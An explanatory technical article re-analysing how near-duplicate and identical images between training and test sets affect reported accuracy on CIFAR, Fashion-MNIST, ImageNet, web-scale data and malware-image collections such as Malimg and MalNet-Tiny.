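ResNet-110, a network with 110 layers, made no errors at all on the leaked CIFAR-10 images, against 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100 it got 2.9% of the leaked images wrong, against 26.1% overall. Barz and Denzler trained six networks in all and tested each on the old and new test sets. These are the error rates, in per cent:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
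|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet-272-200 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

On average, the error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. In their abstract, Barz and Denzler describe this as a drop in accuracy of "between 9% and 14% relative to the original performance". This is easy to misread, because the percentages are relative increases in the error rate. For example, PyramidNet's error on CIFAR-100 rose from 17.05% to 19.38%, which is 13.7% more errors but only 2.33 points less accuracy. Across the table, the relative increases run from 7.7% to 13.7%. *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers* (2025) gives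 the result as a 9–14% drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, where no network lost more than 0.52 points.

### Harder replacements

Even these smaller figures overstate the effect of the copies, as a calculation for ResNet-110 shows. It got 2,605 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images wrong. About 26 of those errors were on the 891 leaked images, which leaves 2,579 on the 9,109 clean ones, an error rate of 28.3%. If the replacements had been as hard as the clean images, the error on ciFAIR-100 would also have been about 28.3%, but it was 29.2%. The leaked images therefore account for about 2.3 points of the 3.2-point rise, and the other 0.9 points come from replacements that were harder than the average clean image. ResNet-110 must have got roughly 38% of the replacements wrong. That estimate assumes an average error rate on the 104 images with duplicates only inside the test set, but the figure would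 be at least 35% however many of those it got wrong.

The same calculation changes the CIFAR-10 result more. If ResNet-110 made no errors on the leaked images, its 526 errors all fall on the 9,714 clean ones, a rate of 5.4%. The leaked images then lowered the reported error by 0.15 points, but the error on ciFAIR-10 was 0.51 points higher than reported. More than two thirds of that rise comes from the replacement images, about 16% of which the network misclassified. Each of the other five networks also misclassified the CIFAR-10 replacements at more than twice its usual rate.

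A larger experiment supports this reading. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images, also from Tiny Images. They matched the original mix of search words and removed any image with a near-duplicate in CIFAR-10. Their version of ResNet-110 had an error rate of 6.5% on the original test set and 14.8% on the new one, close to the roughly 16% on the ciFAIR-10 replacements. All 30 classifiers they tested did worse on the new images, by 4 to 15 percentage points.

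Recht and colleagues retuned one network but recovered only 0.6 points of the lost accuracy. Adding half of the new images to its training set hardly raised its accuracy on the other half, so the new images were not of an unfamiliar kind. The researchers concluded that the two test sets differ slightly in ways they could not identify. One possibility is that the pictures left in Tiny Images include some that the original labellers had passed over as unclear. For CIFAR-100, Barz and Denzler also had to infer the labelling rules from the images, because nobody had published them.

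Cross-validation did not predict the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues ran it with five folds on the CIFAR-10 training set, adding the original test set to the training images each time. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five folds. It had scored 93.0% on the original test set and 84.9% on the new one. Copies can explain only a small part of that gap, but the result shows how closely cross-validation scores reflect the peculiarities of a collection.

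The leaked images may also have been easier to classify than the clean ones. ResNet-110 got 28% of the clean CIFAR-100 images wrong. If it would have got only 15% of the leaked images wrong without training on their copies, the copies improved its score by 1.1 points, not the 2.3 points estimated from the 28% error rate. Barz and Denzler did not retrain the network without the copies to measure this.

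### Larger counts

Recht and colleagues also counted the near-duplicates between the original CIFAR-10 training and test sets, and found about 800, nearly three times as many as Barz and Denzler. Their search was more thorough. For every test image, they checked the ten closest training images by pixel distance and the ten closest by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Barz and Denzler looked at one neighbour per image and stopped early. Recht and colleagues counted two images as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for changes of zoom and colour, stretching and small shifts. This definition is not obviously wider than one that includes "very similar" pairs.

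*Watertight Data Splits* (Whitton, 2025), a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, confirms that the earlier search missed some duplicates. It reports 196 more test images in ciFAIR-10 with duplicates in the training set, which brings the known total for CIFAR-10 to 482. In ciFAIR-100, the new search added only about 4% to the original 891. Whitton announced a corrected collection, ciFAIRer, and began training a network to find duplicates with little human help. Because 482 real examples were too few, the training data also included 4,000 artificial ones.

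*Datamodels* (2022) gives the largest estimate. The study trained many networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and, for each test image, fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which training images were in the subset. The training images with the largest weights in the formula help most with that test image. Crowd workers then compared each test image with its highest-weighted training images. For about 10% of the test set, more than half of the workers picked the same training image as showing the same object or scene. Their instructions told them to include the same car seen from another angle, which Recht and colleagues would have left out.

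The choice between 3% and 8% makes little difference to the score. Most classifiers were right on 99–100% of the 800 images that Recht and colleagues found. If a classifier scores 93% overall and is right on all 800, its accuracy on the remaining images is 92.4%, so the leaked images add 0.6 points. Recht and colleagues estimated that near-duplicates could explain at most one point.

### A stable ranking of networks that memorise

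People used CIFAR mainly to compare designs, so a distorted ranking would have been worse than a distorted score, but the ranking barely changed. On CIFAR-100, the six networks ranked in the same order on both test sets. On CIFAR-10, only WRN and DenseNet swapped places, and they had originally differed by one error in 10,000 test images. The copies therefore had not misled researchers about which of these designs was best.

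This is less reassuring about unpublished designs. All six networks could memorise, so all benefited from the duplicates. Barz and Denzler point out that a smaller network might generalise just as well but fail to memorise the duplicates. Such a network would have scored worse on CIFAR, and its designers might have dropped it.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) supports this concern. It measures memorisation by how well a network can predict random labels for its training images, and uses a penalty during training to reduce memorisation. The penalty lowered performance on CIFAR-100 more than on ciFAIR-100, so part of the apparent benefit of memorisation on CIFAR-100 came from the duplicates. The experiment used one type of network and does not show how many good designs the old test set may have put at a disadvantage.

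The networks in Barz and Denzler's table are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the images. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which studies when a classifier should pass a decision to a human expert, uses ciFAIR-100 because CIFAR-100 contains duplicates.

### Fashion-MNIST

In *Training on test data*, Geier (2019) applied the same approach to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes from an online shop. An analyst compared pairs that a network had ranked as similar, moving on to the next class after judging 20 pairs to be different. Two garments counted as very similar if their shapes and outlines nearly matched, their tones looked the same at a glance, and they differed by at most one feature, such as a button or a zip. Many such pairs may show separate products, so this standard is looser than requiring both images to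 come from the same camera shot.

Geier removed 5.98% of the 10,000 test images without replacing them, so harder replacements could not have lowered the scores. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 82.0% for a linear classifier, from 75.9% to 75.4% for a perceptron (another linear method), from 78.9% to 78.3% for a decision tree, and from 84.4% to 84.0% for a random forest.

Memorisation is a poor explanation for these falls. A linear classifier for these images has fewer than 8,000 weights, too few to store 60,000 training pictures, yet its score fell the most. Its scores imply that it was right on about 97% of the removed images, compared with about 91% for the random forest, which can memorise far more. The removed garments were probably plain, typical examples that a simple rule classifies correctly. Geier acknowledges that removing them makes the test set less like the real mix of clothes, but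 considers this acceptable in a benchmark meant to test whether a classifier generalises beyond its training images.

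## ImageNet: copies that carry a different label

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR. Most of its identical copies lower scores, rather than raising them as in CIFAR, because the same picture has different labels in the training and test sets.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers usually test on the validation images. Ramos and colleagues found identical training copies for 1.58% of the validation images and near-identical ones for another 1.78%. For the test images, the rates are 1.54% and 1.95%.

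### A lower score on leaked images

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, labelled 80.37% of the validation images correctly, but only 30.16% of the 789 that have an identical copy in the training set. The training copy has a different label for 778 of these, and the network labelled 29.18% of them correctly. The labels match for the other 11, and the network got all of them right. ResNet-152, a deeper version, scored 82.83% overall and 31.69% on the 789.

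An accuracy of 80.37% on 50,000 images means 40,185 correct answers, of which 238 were on the 789 leaked images. Dropping those images leaves 39,947 correct answers out of 49,211, or 81.18%. The earlier formula for the overstatement, s × (L − C), gives 0.0158 × (30.16 − 81.18), or −0.8 points, so the usual score is lower than the score on the remaining images.

For near-identical copies, Ramos and colleagues report 96.06% accuracy where the labels match and 30.99% where they differ. But their near-identical group has 1,680 images, which is exactly the 789 identical ones plus 891 more, and 891 is 1.78% of 50,000. The group therefore appears to include the identical copies. Subtracting them gives a different picture:

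| Copy in the training set | Label of the copy | Validation images | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | 11 | 100% |
| Identical | Different | 778 | 29% |
| Near-identical | Same | 801 | 96% |
| Near-identical | Different | 90 | 47% |
| None found | – | 48,320 | 81% |

Labels conflict for 99% of the identical copies but only 10% of the near-identical ones, so the identical copies lower the score and the near-identical ones raise it. Removing the identical copies raises ResNet-50's accuracy to 81.18%, and removing the near-identical ones as well lowers it to 81.00%.

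The perfect score on the 11 images is weak evidence of memorisation, since a network with 81% accuracy would get all 11 right about once in ten tries. The 96% on 801 images cannot be luck, and other work suggests that memorisation contributes to it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimates how much a single training image changes a network's chance of classifying a single test image correctly. In the pairs with the largest effects, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session.

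The effect of such pairs depends on which ones a search finds. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) checked candidate pairs by hand and accepted 269 validation images as near-duplicates of training images. Removing these images changed the accuracy of two networks by at most 0.03 points, which means the networks did no better on them than on other images.

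### Why the surviving copies disagree

ImageNet contains copies with conflicting labels because its makers removed duplicates only within each class. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) describe taking their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts. For each class, they searched for its names on several image search engines, removed duplicates from the results, and paid crowd workers to check the remaining pictures. The workers saw the definition of that one class and marked the pictures that contained an example of it.

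This procedure does not compare images across classes. If a photograph came up in searches for two classes and the workers accepted it for both, it entered the collection twice, under a different label each time. The makers gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images but tried to follow the same process.

Direct comparisons of pixels support this explanation. *When does dough become a bagel?* and Kisel and colleagues both report 797 validation images with an exact duplicate in the training set, always under a different label. The 29 pairs of exact duplicates within the validation set also have different labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* concludes that ImageNet's makers removed duplicates within classes but not across them. If so, there were once exact copies with matching labels too, but the filter removed them. The 11 pairs with matching labels that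 Ramos and colleagues found are probably not exact duplicates, since their study compared embeddings, not pixels. A filter that caught only very close copies within a class would also explain why so many near-identical pairs with matching labels survived.

The full ImageNet, with about 22,000 classes, contains more extreme cases. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of memorisation in neural networks, found one photograph of a flower in 72 different classes. Some of the labels reflect disagreement about the species, and others are plainly wrong.

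In many of the conflicting pairs in the 1,000-class version, both labels are correct. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, each of which has its own class. Some classes also overlap, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in that class show sunglasses. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out that a classifier can be marked wrong on such images for giving a correct label other than the chosen one.

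*When does dough become a bagel?* measured how often this happens among the leaked images. An earlier project had listed every acceptable label for 20,000 validation images, including 320 of the leaked ones. These 320 have 331 copies in the training set. For 219 of the copies (66%), the training label was also acceptable for the validation image, so most of the conflicts are not labelling mistakes.

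### Memorised labels and ambiguous pictures

ResNet-50 may have scored 29% on images with conflicting copies because it memorised the training labels and repeated them, or because these images are hard to assign to a single class even without a copy in training. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the network memorised the leaked images. But if it had repeated the training label every time, its accuracy would have been 0%, because that label always differs from the validation label. It must have given a different label for at least 29% of the images.

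Retraining can separate the two explanations. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports what happened when researchers at Google removed all the exact duplicates of validation images from the training set and trained two networks again. One was a ResNet-50. The other, ViT-3B, was a network with about 3 billion weights that had first learned from a huge private collection of images and then received a short course of training on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy by the single official label and by the lists of acceptable labels:

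| Network | Copies in training | Official label, all images | Official label, leaked images | Any acceptable label, all images | Any acceptable label, leaked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Kept | 76.0% | 26.9% | 84.8% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Removed | 76.0% | 40.2% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| ViT-3B | Kept | 89.5% | 42.5% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| ViT-3B | Removed | 89.4% | 45.1% | 97.4% | 94.0% |

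Training ResNet-50 without the copies raised its accuracy on the 797 leaked images by 13.3 points, far more than chance would explain. So the model trained with the copies had memorised some of the conflicting labels. But even without them, ResNet-50 got only 40.2% of the leaked images right, compared with about 77% of the clean ones, so the copies don't cause most of the gap.

By the same figures, dropping the 797 images from the test would have raised this ResNet-50's score by about 0.8 points, much as it did in the experiment by Ramos and colleagues. Memorised labels account for only 0.2 of those points (0.0159 × 13.3). The other 0.6 come from images that would have been hard to score well on even without the copies. The overall score did not rise after retraining, but variation between two training runs could easily hide a difference of 0.2 points.

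Kisel and colleagues provide a second check by testing a network that had never trained on ImageNet's labels, a large version of OpenCLIP (the open-source counterpart of CLIP). Dropping the 797 images raised its accuracy from 84.61% to 85.27%, which implies it got about 44% of them right. EfficientNetV2, which had trained on ImageNet, went from 85.56% to 86.51%, which implies it got about 27% right. The two networks were almost equally accurate overall, so the 17-point difference on the leaked images is probably due mainly to memorised labels. OpenCLIP's 44% is also close to the 40% and 45% of the two retrained networks.

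When any acceptable label counts as correct, the original ResNet-50 scores 80.1% on the leaked images, less than five points below its overall score. Many of its supposed errors came from scoring it against only one label.

Exact duplicates in ImageNet put networks that memorise at a disadvantage, whereas the copies in CIFAR favoured them. The duplicates lowered ResNet-50's score by about 0.2 points and ViT-3B's by about 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from chance. *When does dough become a bagel?* suggests that ViT-3B was less sensitive to the copies because its final training on ImageNet was short. A bias of 0.2 points matters only when comparing networks with almost equal scores.

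### Copies in web-scale training data

The captioned web pictures used to train some networks may include ImageNet's validation images without their official labels. Ramos and colleagues tested a small OpenCLIP network trained on LAION. To classify a picture, the network compares the picture's embedding with an embedding of each class name and chooses the closest class. This is called zero-shot classification because the network needs no labelled examples of the classes.

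The network correctly classified 67.65% of the 2,281 validation images with a near-identical copy in LAION, and 53.54% of the others. If the copies caused the whole gap, they raised its overall accuracy by 0.64 points, to 54.18%. The copies have no official labels that could systematically conflict with the validation labels and lower the score, and a caption may even contain the name of the class.

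But the leaked images may simply be easier here too, since a picture that many websites have copied may be more likely to show its subject clearly. Ramos and colleagues compared the leaked images with a random sample of 2,281 validation images, on which accuracy was 54.84%. Chance would move the score on that many images by only about one point, so the small size of the subset does not explain the gap. The comparison does not test whether the leaked images are easier, because the random sample matches them in number but not in class or difficulty.

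Differences in difficulty can be large enough to explain the whole gap of about 14 points between leaked and other images in the OpenCLIP experiment. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* compares three new test sets drawn from the same pool of photographs, all with checked labels. The sets differ in how often crowd workers had selected each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below that on the original validation set to 2.1 points above it, a spread of about 14 points.

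Accuracy on the 271 validation images with an identical copy in LAION was 60.15%. The group of 2,281 appears to include these images, and without them its accuracy would be about 69%. This is another reason to doubt that seeing the test picture during training was the main advantage, because if it were, an identical copy should help at least as much as an altered one.

The best test is to train again without the copies. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with about 200 million LAION images. For each ImageNet validation image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the validation image. This removed 377,340 images. A CLIP network trained on the rest scored 62.12% on the validation set, the same as one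 trained on all 200 million.

The exact match is partly luck. When the researchers removed between 139,000 and 274,000 images for their similarity to other test sets, accuracy on the validation set varied from 62.30% to 62.49%. An effect of one or two tenths of a point could go unnoticed, but one of 0.64 points would be harder to miss. The rule also kept LAION copies of validation images that have an exact duplicate in ImageNet's training set, because no image can be more similar than an exact duplicate. Such validation images make up only 1.6% of the set.

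Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION for only 70 validation images, while Ramos and colleagues found them for 2,281. The two teams used different CLIP networks to compute similarity, so their thresholds are not equivalent. Many of the 2,281 may be similar pictures rather than copies. If so, the higher accuracy on them is less likely to come from memorisation.

Other work on large training collections also found little effect. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports that 5,536 of the ImageNet validation images (11%) have near-duplicates in JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images. Dropping those validation images barely changed the results. *Reversible Column Networks* (2022) reports about 1,200 copies of test images in a collection of web pictures. Leaving them in the training data raised the ImageNet score by less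 than 0.1 points. The paper attributes this small effect to the absence of the true labels.

Similar training images can still raise test accuracy a great deal without being copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated their experiment with ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, and removed 8.3 million LAION images. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 48.6% to 43.2%. Only 3.1% of the drawings had a near-duplicate in LAION, so losing those copies could account for at most 3.1 of the 5.4 points. The rest of the fall must come from losing other images that resembled the drawings.

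## Malware drawn as images: why different programs yield the same picture

Researchers make malware images by converting program files into pixels, and the conversion can turn two different files into the same picture. Removing repeated program files, the usual precaution, therefore leaves many duplicate images in place. Duplicate photographs usually enter a collection differently, because several websites carry the same photograph.

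### From bytes to pixels

A program file is a long sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. To make a byteplot, software reads each byte as the brightness of one pixel, with 0 as black and 255 as white, and starts a new row whenever the current one reaches a fixed width. The file itself doesn't specify a width. Lakshmanan Nataraj and three colleagues, who introduced byteplots in 2011, based it on the size of the file. *Malware Images*, Nataraj's slides for that work, gives a width of 32 pixels for files under 10 kB, 128 for files of 30 to 60 kB and 1,024 for files over 1,000 kB, a choice "based on visual experiments". A file of 46,080 bytes becomes a picture 128 pixels wide and 360 high.

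The sections of a program appear as bands of different texture. Code looks different from text, and the zeros that pad a section form a solid black band.

Byteplots are popular because they are quick to make. In *A Comparative Assessment of Malware Classification*, Nataraj, Yegneswaran and colleagues (2011) needed about 60 milliseconds to draw a program and summarise its texture, but about four minutes to run the same program in a sealed-off computer and record its behaviour. Byteplots also require no disassembly, the slow work of translating machine code back into readable instructions.

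### Why members of a family look alike

Most new malware is a modification of existing malware, so the variants have almost the same content, according to *Signal Processing for Malware Analysis*, a web page of the UCSB laboratory where Nataraj worked. *A Signal Processing Approach To Malware Analysis* (Nataraj, 2015) gives an extreme example from the Regin family, in which two variants are both 13,284 bytes long and differ in seven bytes. Their byteplots therefore differ in seven pixels.

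Many malware authors also run their programs through a packer, which compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine, called a stub, that restores the original when somebody runs it. Variants usually still resemble each other after packing, even though it changes nearly every byte, because a packer follows a fixed procedure and turns similar programs into similar packed programs. Many packers also encrypt with a key of fixed size, which leaves repeating patterns in the packed file.

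One family can therefore have several distinct looks. Among 151 programs of the Mydoom family, Nataraj and colleagues found three tight clusters of byteplots. The largest contained 124 programs, all packed with a tool called UPX, and the others contained 15 and 12.

To classify a program, they shrank its byteplot to 64 by 64 pixels and applied 20 filters, each responding to stripes of a certain width and direction. They averaged each filter's response within each block of a four-by-four grid, which gave 320 numbers. They then applied the nearest-neighbour rule, with a vote among the three closest training programs.

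The first byteplot study used this kind of rule and correctly labelled 98.08% of the programs in Malimg, a collection of 25 families. Nataraj later repeated the test with a single neighbour and ten-fold cross-validation, and got 97.4%. Neither figure shows whether the classifier recognised a family or just a copy. In ten-fold cross-validation, if a test image has one copy in the collection, there is a 90% chance that the copy is in the training set. Some families in Malimg consist almost entirely of copies. Larson and Leach found that all 142 pictures of one family, Obfuscator.AD, form a single group of near-duplicates.

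The rule does worse on families whose members look different. In a set of 393 programs from six families, it labelled all 151 Mydoom programs correctly but only 54 of the 66 from Virut, whose byteplots are mostly dissimilar. On a much larger set of 531 families, its accuracy was 72.8%. It made no mistakes on 33 of those families, but on 23 others it labelled fewer than one in ten programs correctly. Some of the failures occurred because the antivirus program that supplied the labels treated variants of one family as separate families.

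Nataraj and colleagues say that their method handles packing as long as the training set contains the packers used in the test set, which means it works when a test program has a close counterpart in training. That is enough for catching slightly altered versions of known programs, but the score then gives little evidence of how well the method catches variants that have changed more.

Family labels are also less reliable than labels for photographs. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) cites an average of ten hours for an analyst to fully examine one unfamiliar program. Most collections instead take their labels from antivirus products, which often use different names for the same family. Joyce and colleagues collected 3,095 Windows programs from 454 families that security companies had described in detailed reports. A majority vote of antivirus products gave the right family for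 only 62% of the programs. Two identical pictures from the same family can therefore have different labels.

### An audit of ten collections

Larson and Leach measured duplication in ten collections of malware pictures, including Malimg and their own byteplots of the MOTIF programs. They used pixel hashes to find exact duplicates and counted two different pictures as near-duplicates if their pHashes differed by at most four bits.

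| Collection | Bytes in the picture | Exact duplicates | Near-duplicates | Split | Leaked test images, exact only | Leaked test images, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | Whole Windows file | 15.1% | 22.5% | Random | 14.6% | about 33% |
| MaleVis | Whole Windows file | 7.3% | 59.5% | Published | 5.1% | 50.6% |
| MaleX | Whole Windows file | 13.3% | 32.9% | Random | 13.1% | 40.5% |
| MOTIF | Whole Windows file | 2.2% | 19.7% | – | – | – |
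| Virus-MNIST | First 1,024 bytes | 35.7% | 11.0% | – | – | – |
| Dumpware10 | Memory of the running program | 0% | 22% | Published | 0% | 14.6% |
| MalNet-Image | Android code | 16.6% | at least 36.8% | Published | 14.4% | 40.7% |
| MalNet-Tiny | Android code | 16.9% | 26.4% | Published | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| MalVis | Android code | 15.6% | at least 50.8% | Random | 14.2% | at least 48.3% |
| AndroDex | Android code | 35.7% | 19.3% | Random | 32.3% | 44.3% |

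The column for exact duplicates gives the share of all pictures that have a pixel-identical copy. For the next column, Larson and Leach kept one picture from each set of identical ones, then counted how many of the remaining pictures had a near-duplicate, so the second figure can be lower than the first. "At least" marks searches that counted only pictures with identical pHashes. The AndroDex figures leave out the disguised versions of programs in that collection.

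Even Dumpware10, the malware dataset with the lowest measured leakage, has a larger share of leaked test images than CIFAR-100. The share of exact duplicates also varies between datasets. In MaleVis, nine out of ten leaked test images have a near-duplicate in the training set but no exact duplicate, so a search for identical pixels would miss them. In MalNet-Tiny, about two fifths of the leaked images have an exact duplicate.

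The collections' makers published four of the splits, so the leakage affects everyone who uses them. *Image-Based Malware Type Classification on MalNet-Image Tiny*, from April 2026, still uses the published MalNet-Tiny split, which has 61,201 images for training, 8,743 for validation and 17,486 for testing. By the audit's figures, about 6,300 of those test images have an exact or near-duplicate in the training set.

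### Why removing repeated files fails

MalNet-Tiny is a smaller version of MalNet-Image, a collection of 1.26 million pictures of Android apps. An Android app comes as a package called an APK, which contains the program's code along with its artwork, settings and signing certificate. In *MalNet*, Freitas, Duggal and Chau (2021) took only the code from each package, stored in a DEX file, and drew its bytes as an image.

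The collection includes only packages with distinct file hashes, and Larson and Leach confirmed that no package appears twice. But the hash is computed from the whole package, while the picture is drawn only from the code, so apps that differ only in certificate and version string have different hashes but identical pictures. Larson and Leach also mention repackaged apps and shared libraries as sources of identical code.

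As a result, 14.9% of the test images in MalNet-Tiny, about 2,600 pictures, are pixel-identical to a training image. Removing repeated files would not remove any of them, because no file repeats.

The problem also affects malware images other than byteplots. *MalVis* (2025) introduced images of Android code that show how random the bytes are in each 32-byte stretch and how often short byte sequences occur. Every file in that collection has a unique hash, yet 15.6% of the images have an identical copy.

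In MaleX, which contains about a million Windows programs, the cause must be different, because its byteplots cover the whole file. At full size, a byteplot preserves every byte, except perhaps those in an incomplete last row, so two different files would almost never match. But MaleX resizes every byteplot to 256 by 256 pixels. For a 500 kB program, each pixel then represents nearly eight bytes, and rounding can erase a small change to one of them. This probably explains why 13.3% of the byteplots have an identical copy although every file hash is unique.

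Some of these matches are between programs that a classifier is supposed to tell apart. In MaleX, 17,317 programs belong to groups of pixel-identical byteplots that contain both malicious and harmless software. A classifier that receives only the image has to give every program in a group the same label, so it will mislabel at least one program in each group. Such copies can lower a score, as the conflicting labels in ImageNet do.

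AndroDex is the only collection where Larson and Leach found that removing repeated files helps, because it contains repeated files. Removing duplicates by file hash or by pixel hash removes the same 26.0% of its programs. But 44.3% of its test images are leaked, and removing repeated files eliminates only 32.3 percentage points of that. The remaining 12 points come from near-duplicates.

### Copies that the drawing creates

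Larson and Leach attribute all the variation in exact duplication between datasets, from 0% to 35.7%, to which bytes are drawn. Dumpware10 has no exact duplicates because the memory of a running program varies even between members of one family. Images of whole files repeat more often because the files share headers and packer stubs, and images of Android code repeat more often still. Virus-MNIST draws only the start of each file and has the highest rate.

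This explanation fits most of the table but not AndroDex, which has as many exact duplicates as Virus-MNIST. AndroDex's duplicates come from repeated files, so its duplicate rate reflects how its makers collected the programs, not how they drew them. The ten collections differ both in their programs and in how those programs were drawn, so comparing the collections cannot separate the two effects.

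Two collections allow a fairer test because they represent the same programs in different ways. Joyce and colleagues supplied each MOTIF program both as a file and as a feature vector, a list of numbers computed from the file without running it. Among these vectors, 2.2% have a near-duplicate, compared with 19.7% of the byteplots that Larson and Leach drew from the same programs. They conclude that drawing the programs as images introduced the duplication, because headers, packer stubs and padding produce almost the same texture in different programs.

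The gap between 2.2% and 19.7% is hard to interpret precisely because closeness between lists of measurements and closeness between pictures are on different scales. Counting exact duplicates avoids this problem and shows a difference in the same direction, though the numbers are small. An identical copy exists for 0.1% of the vectors, compared with 2.2% of the byteplots.

Joyce and colleagues disarmed the programs in MOTIF so they can't run, by setting two fields in each file's header to zero. This changes only four pixels of a byteplot, far too few to make unrelated programs look alike.

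MaleX offers a larger-scale comparison. In *Malware Detection Using Frequency Domain-Based Image Visualization and Deep Learning*, Mohammed, Nataraj and colleagues (2021) proposed an image built from pairs of neighbouring bytes as an alternative to the byteplot. The sequence 0a 1b c4, for example, contains the pairs 0a1b and 1bc4. The 65,536 possible pairs fit exactly into a 256 by 256 grid. The software counts how often each pair occurs, then applies the discrete cosine transform, which pHash also uses, to spread the few large counts into a texture.

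Only 6.4% of the pair-based pictures have an identical copy, less than half the rate for byteplots of the same programs. Larson and Leach report that 93% of the programs with a copy in the pair-based pictures also have one as byteplots, which is about 62,000 programs. About 77,000 more have an identical copy only as byteplots, so drawing the same files as pair-based pictures removes more than half of the exact duplicates found among the byteplots.

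*Virus-MNIST* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021) draws the first 1,024 bytes of each of 51,880 Windows programs as a 32-by-32-pixel image, leaving out nearly all of the program. These bytes are mostly the file's header, which describes its layout. Programs with very different code can have the same header and therefore yield the same picture, and one picture in the dataset occurs 41 times.

Larson and Leach could not measure leakage in Virus-MNIST, but the earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate. The training set contains 85% of the dataset's images. If the split was random, a test image with one identical copy has an 85% chance of being leaked, and one with more copies has a higher chance. Since 35.7% of the images have a copy, at least 30% of the test images should be leaked.

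The labels are a second problem. Noever and Miller Noever did not know which family each file belonged to, so they ran k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items, on the same 1,024 byte values and treated the nine resulting groups as families. A classifier trained on these pictures therefore learns to reproduce a grouping computed from the same pixels. Larson and Leach ran k-means again and recovered 77% of the labels without training a classifier. Noever and Miller Noever had suggested using the files' hashes to look up their real families, partly to avoid this circularity.

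### Squeezing pictures into a square

Byteplots vary in height with file size, so researchers have to resize them for a neural network. Larson and Leach resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels without keeping its proportions. The images in MaleVis and MalNet-Image had been resized in much the same way.

Besides losing detail, resizing stretches each texture by a different amount. Under Nataraj's width rule, a 55 kB program makes a picture 128 pixels wide and about 430 high. Adding 10 kB of code takes the program past the 60 kB boundary, so its picture becomes 256 pixels wide and about 254 high. Resizing both pictures to a square makes the first wider relative to its height but only slightly changes the proportions of the second. Two programs that share most of their code can then look quite different, so the conversion can hide a relationship as well as create a false one.

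The height of the original picture indicated the file's size. Resizing removes that clue but may leave another, because a larger file's texture becomes finer when it is squeezed into the same square. File size alone can be enough to identify a program's class. In *Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision*, Cardeira (2026) trained a random forest on the file sizes of about 10,000 unpacked programs in 14 classes, and it classified every program correctly in cross-validation. Networks trained on resized byteplots of the same programs also scored 100%. With such data, the score doesn't show whether a network has learned anything about the code.

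### The same bytes in rows of another width

Changing the width of a byteplot moves every row break, even though the bytes and their order stay the same. Suppose that every fourth byte in a file is bright and the rest are dark. The first few rows look like this at two widths:

| Row | Four bytes per row | Five bytes per row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 0 0 0 | 9 0 0 0 9 |
| 2 | 9 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 9 0 |
| 3 | 9 0 0 0 | 0 0 9 0 0 |
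| 4 | 9 0 0 0 | 0 9 0 0 0 |

The bright bytes form a vertical line at the first width and a diagonal at the second. A network that has learned to associate the vertical line with a malware family will not necessarily associate the diagonal with that family.

Larson and Leach measured the effect on Dumpware10, which contains images of each program at four widths: 224, 300 and 4,096 pixels, and the square root of the file size. The four versions of a program look almost identical, and their overall texture statistics agree to within 1.8 grey levels. But they differ in 87–90% of their pixels, and the correlation between them is only 0.44 to 0.51. A search for near-duplicates with the 0.98 threshold used for medical scans would miss them.

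They trained a ResNet-50 at each width and tested each network on the same 861 programs at all four. Average accuracy was 96.8% when the training and test widths matched and 76.3% when they didn't, with a low of 57.1%. Networks did better when the two widths were similar in scale. Accuracy was about 90–92% when one width was 4,096 pixels and the other was the square root of the file size, but much lower when either was paired with one of the two narrow widths. The networks had evidently learned patterns that depend on where the rows break.

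The loss was larger on MOTIF, whose programs Larson and Leach drew as images at five widths. Average accuracy fell by more than half, from 63.8% to 30.7%.

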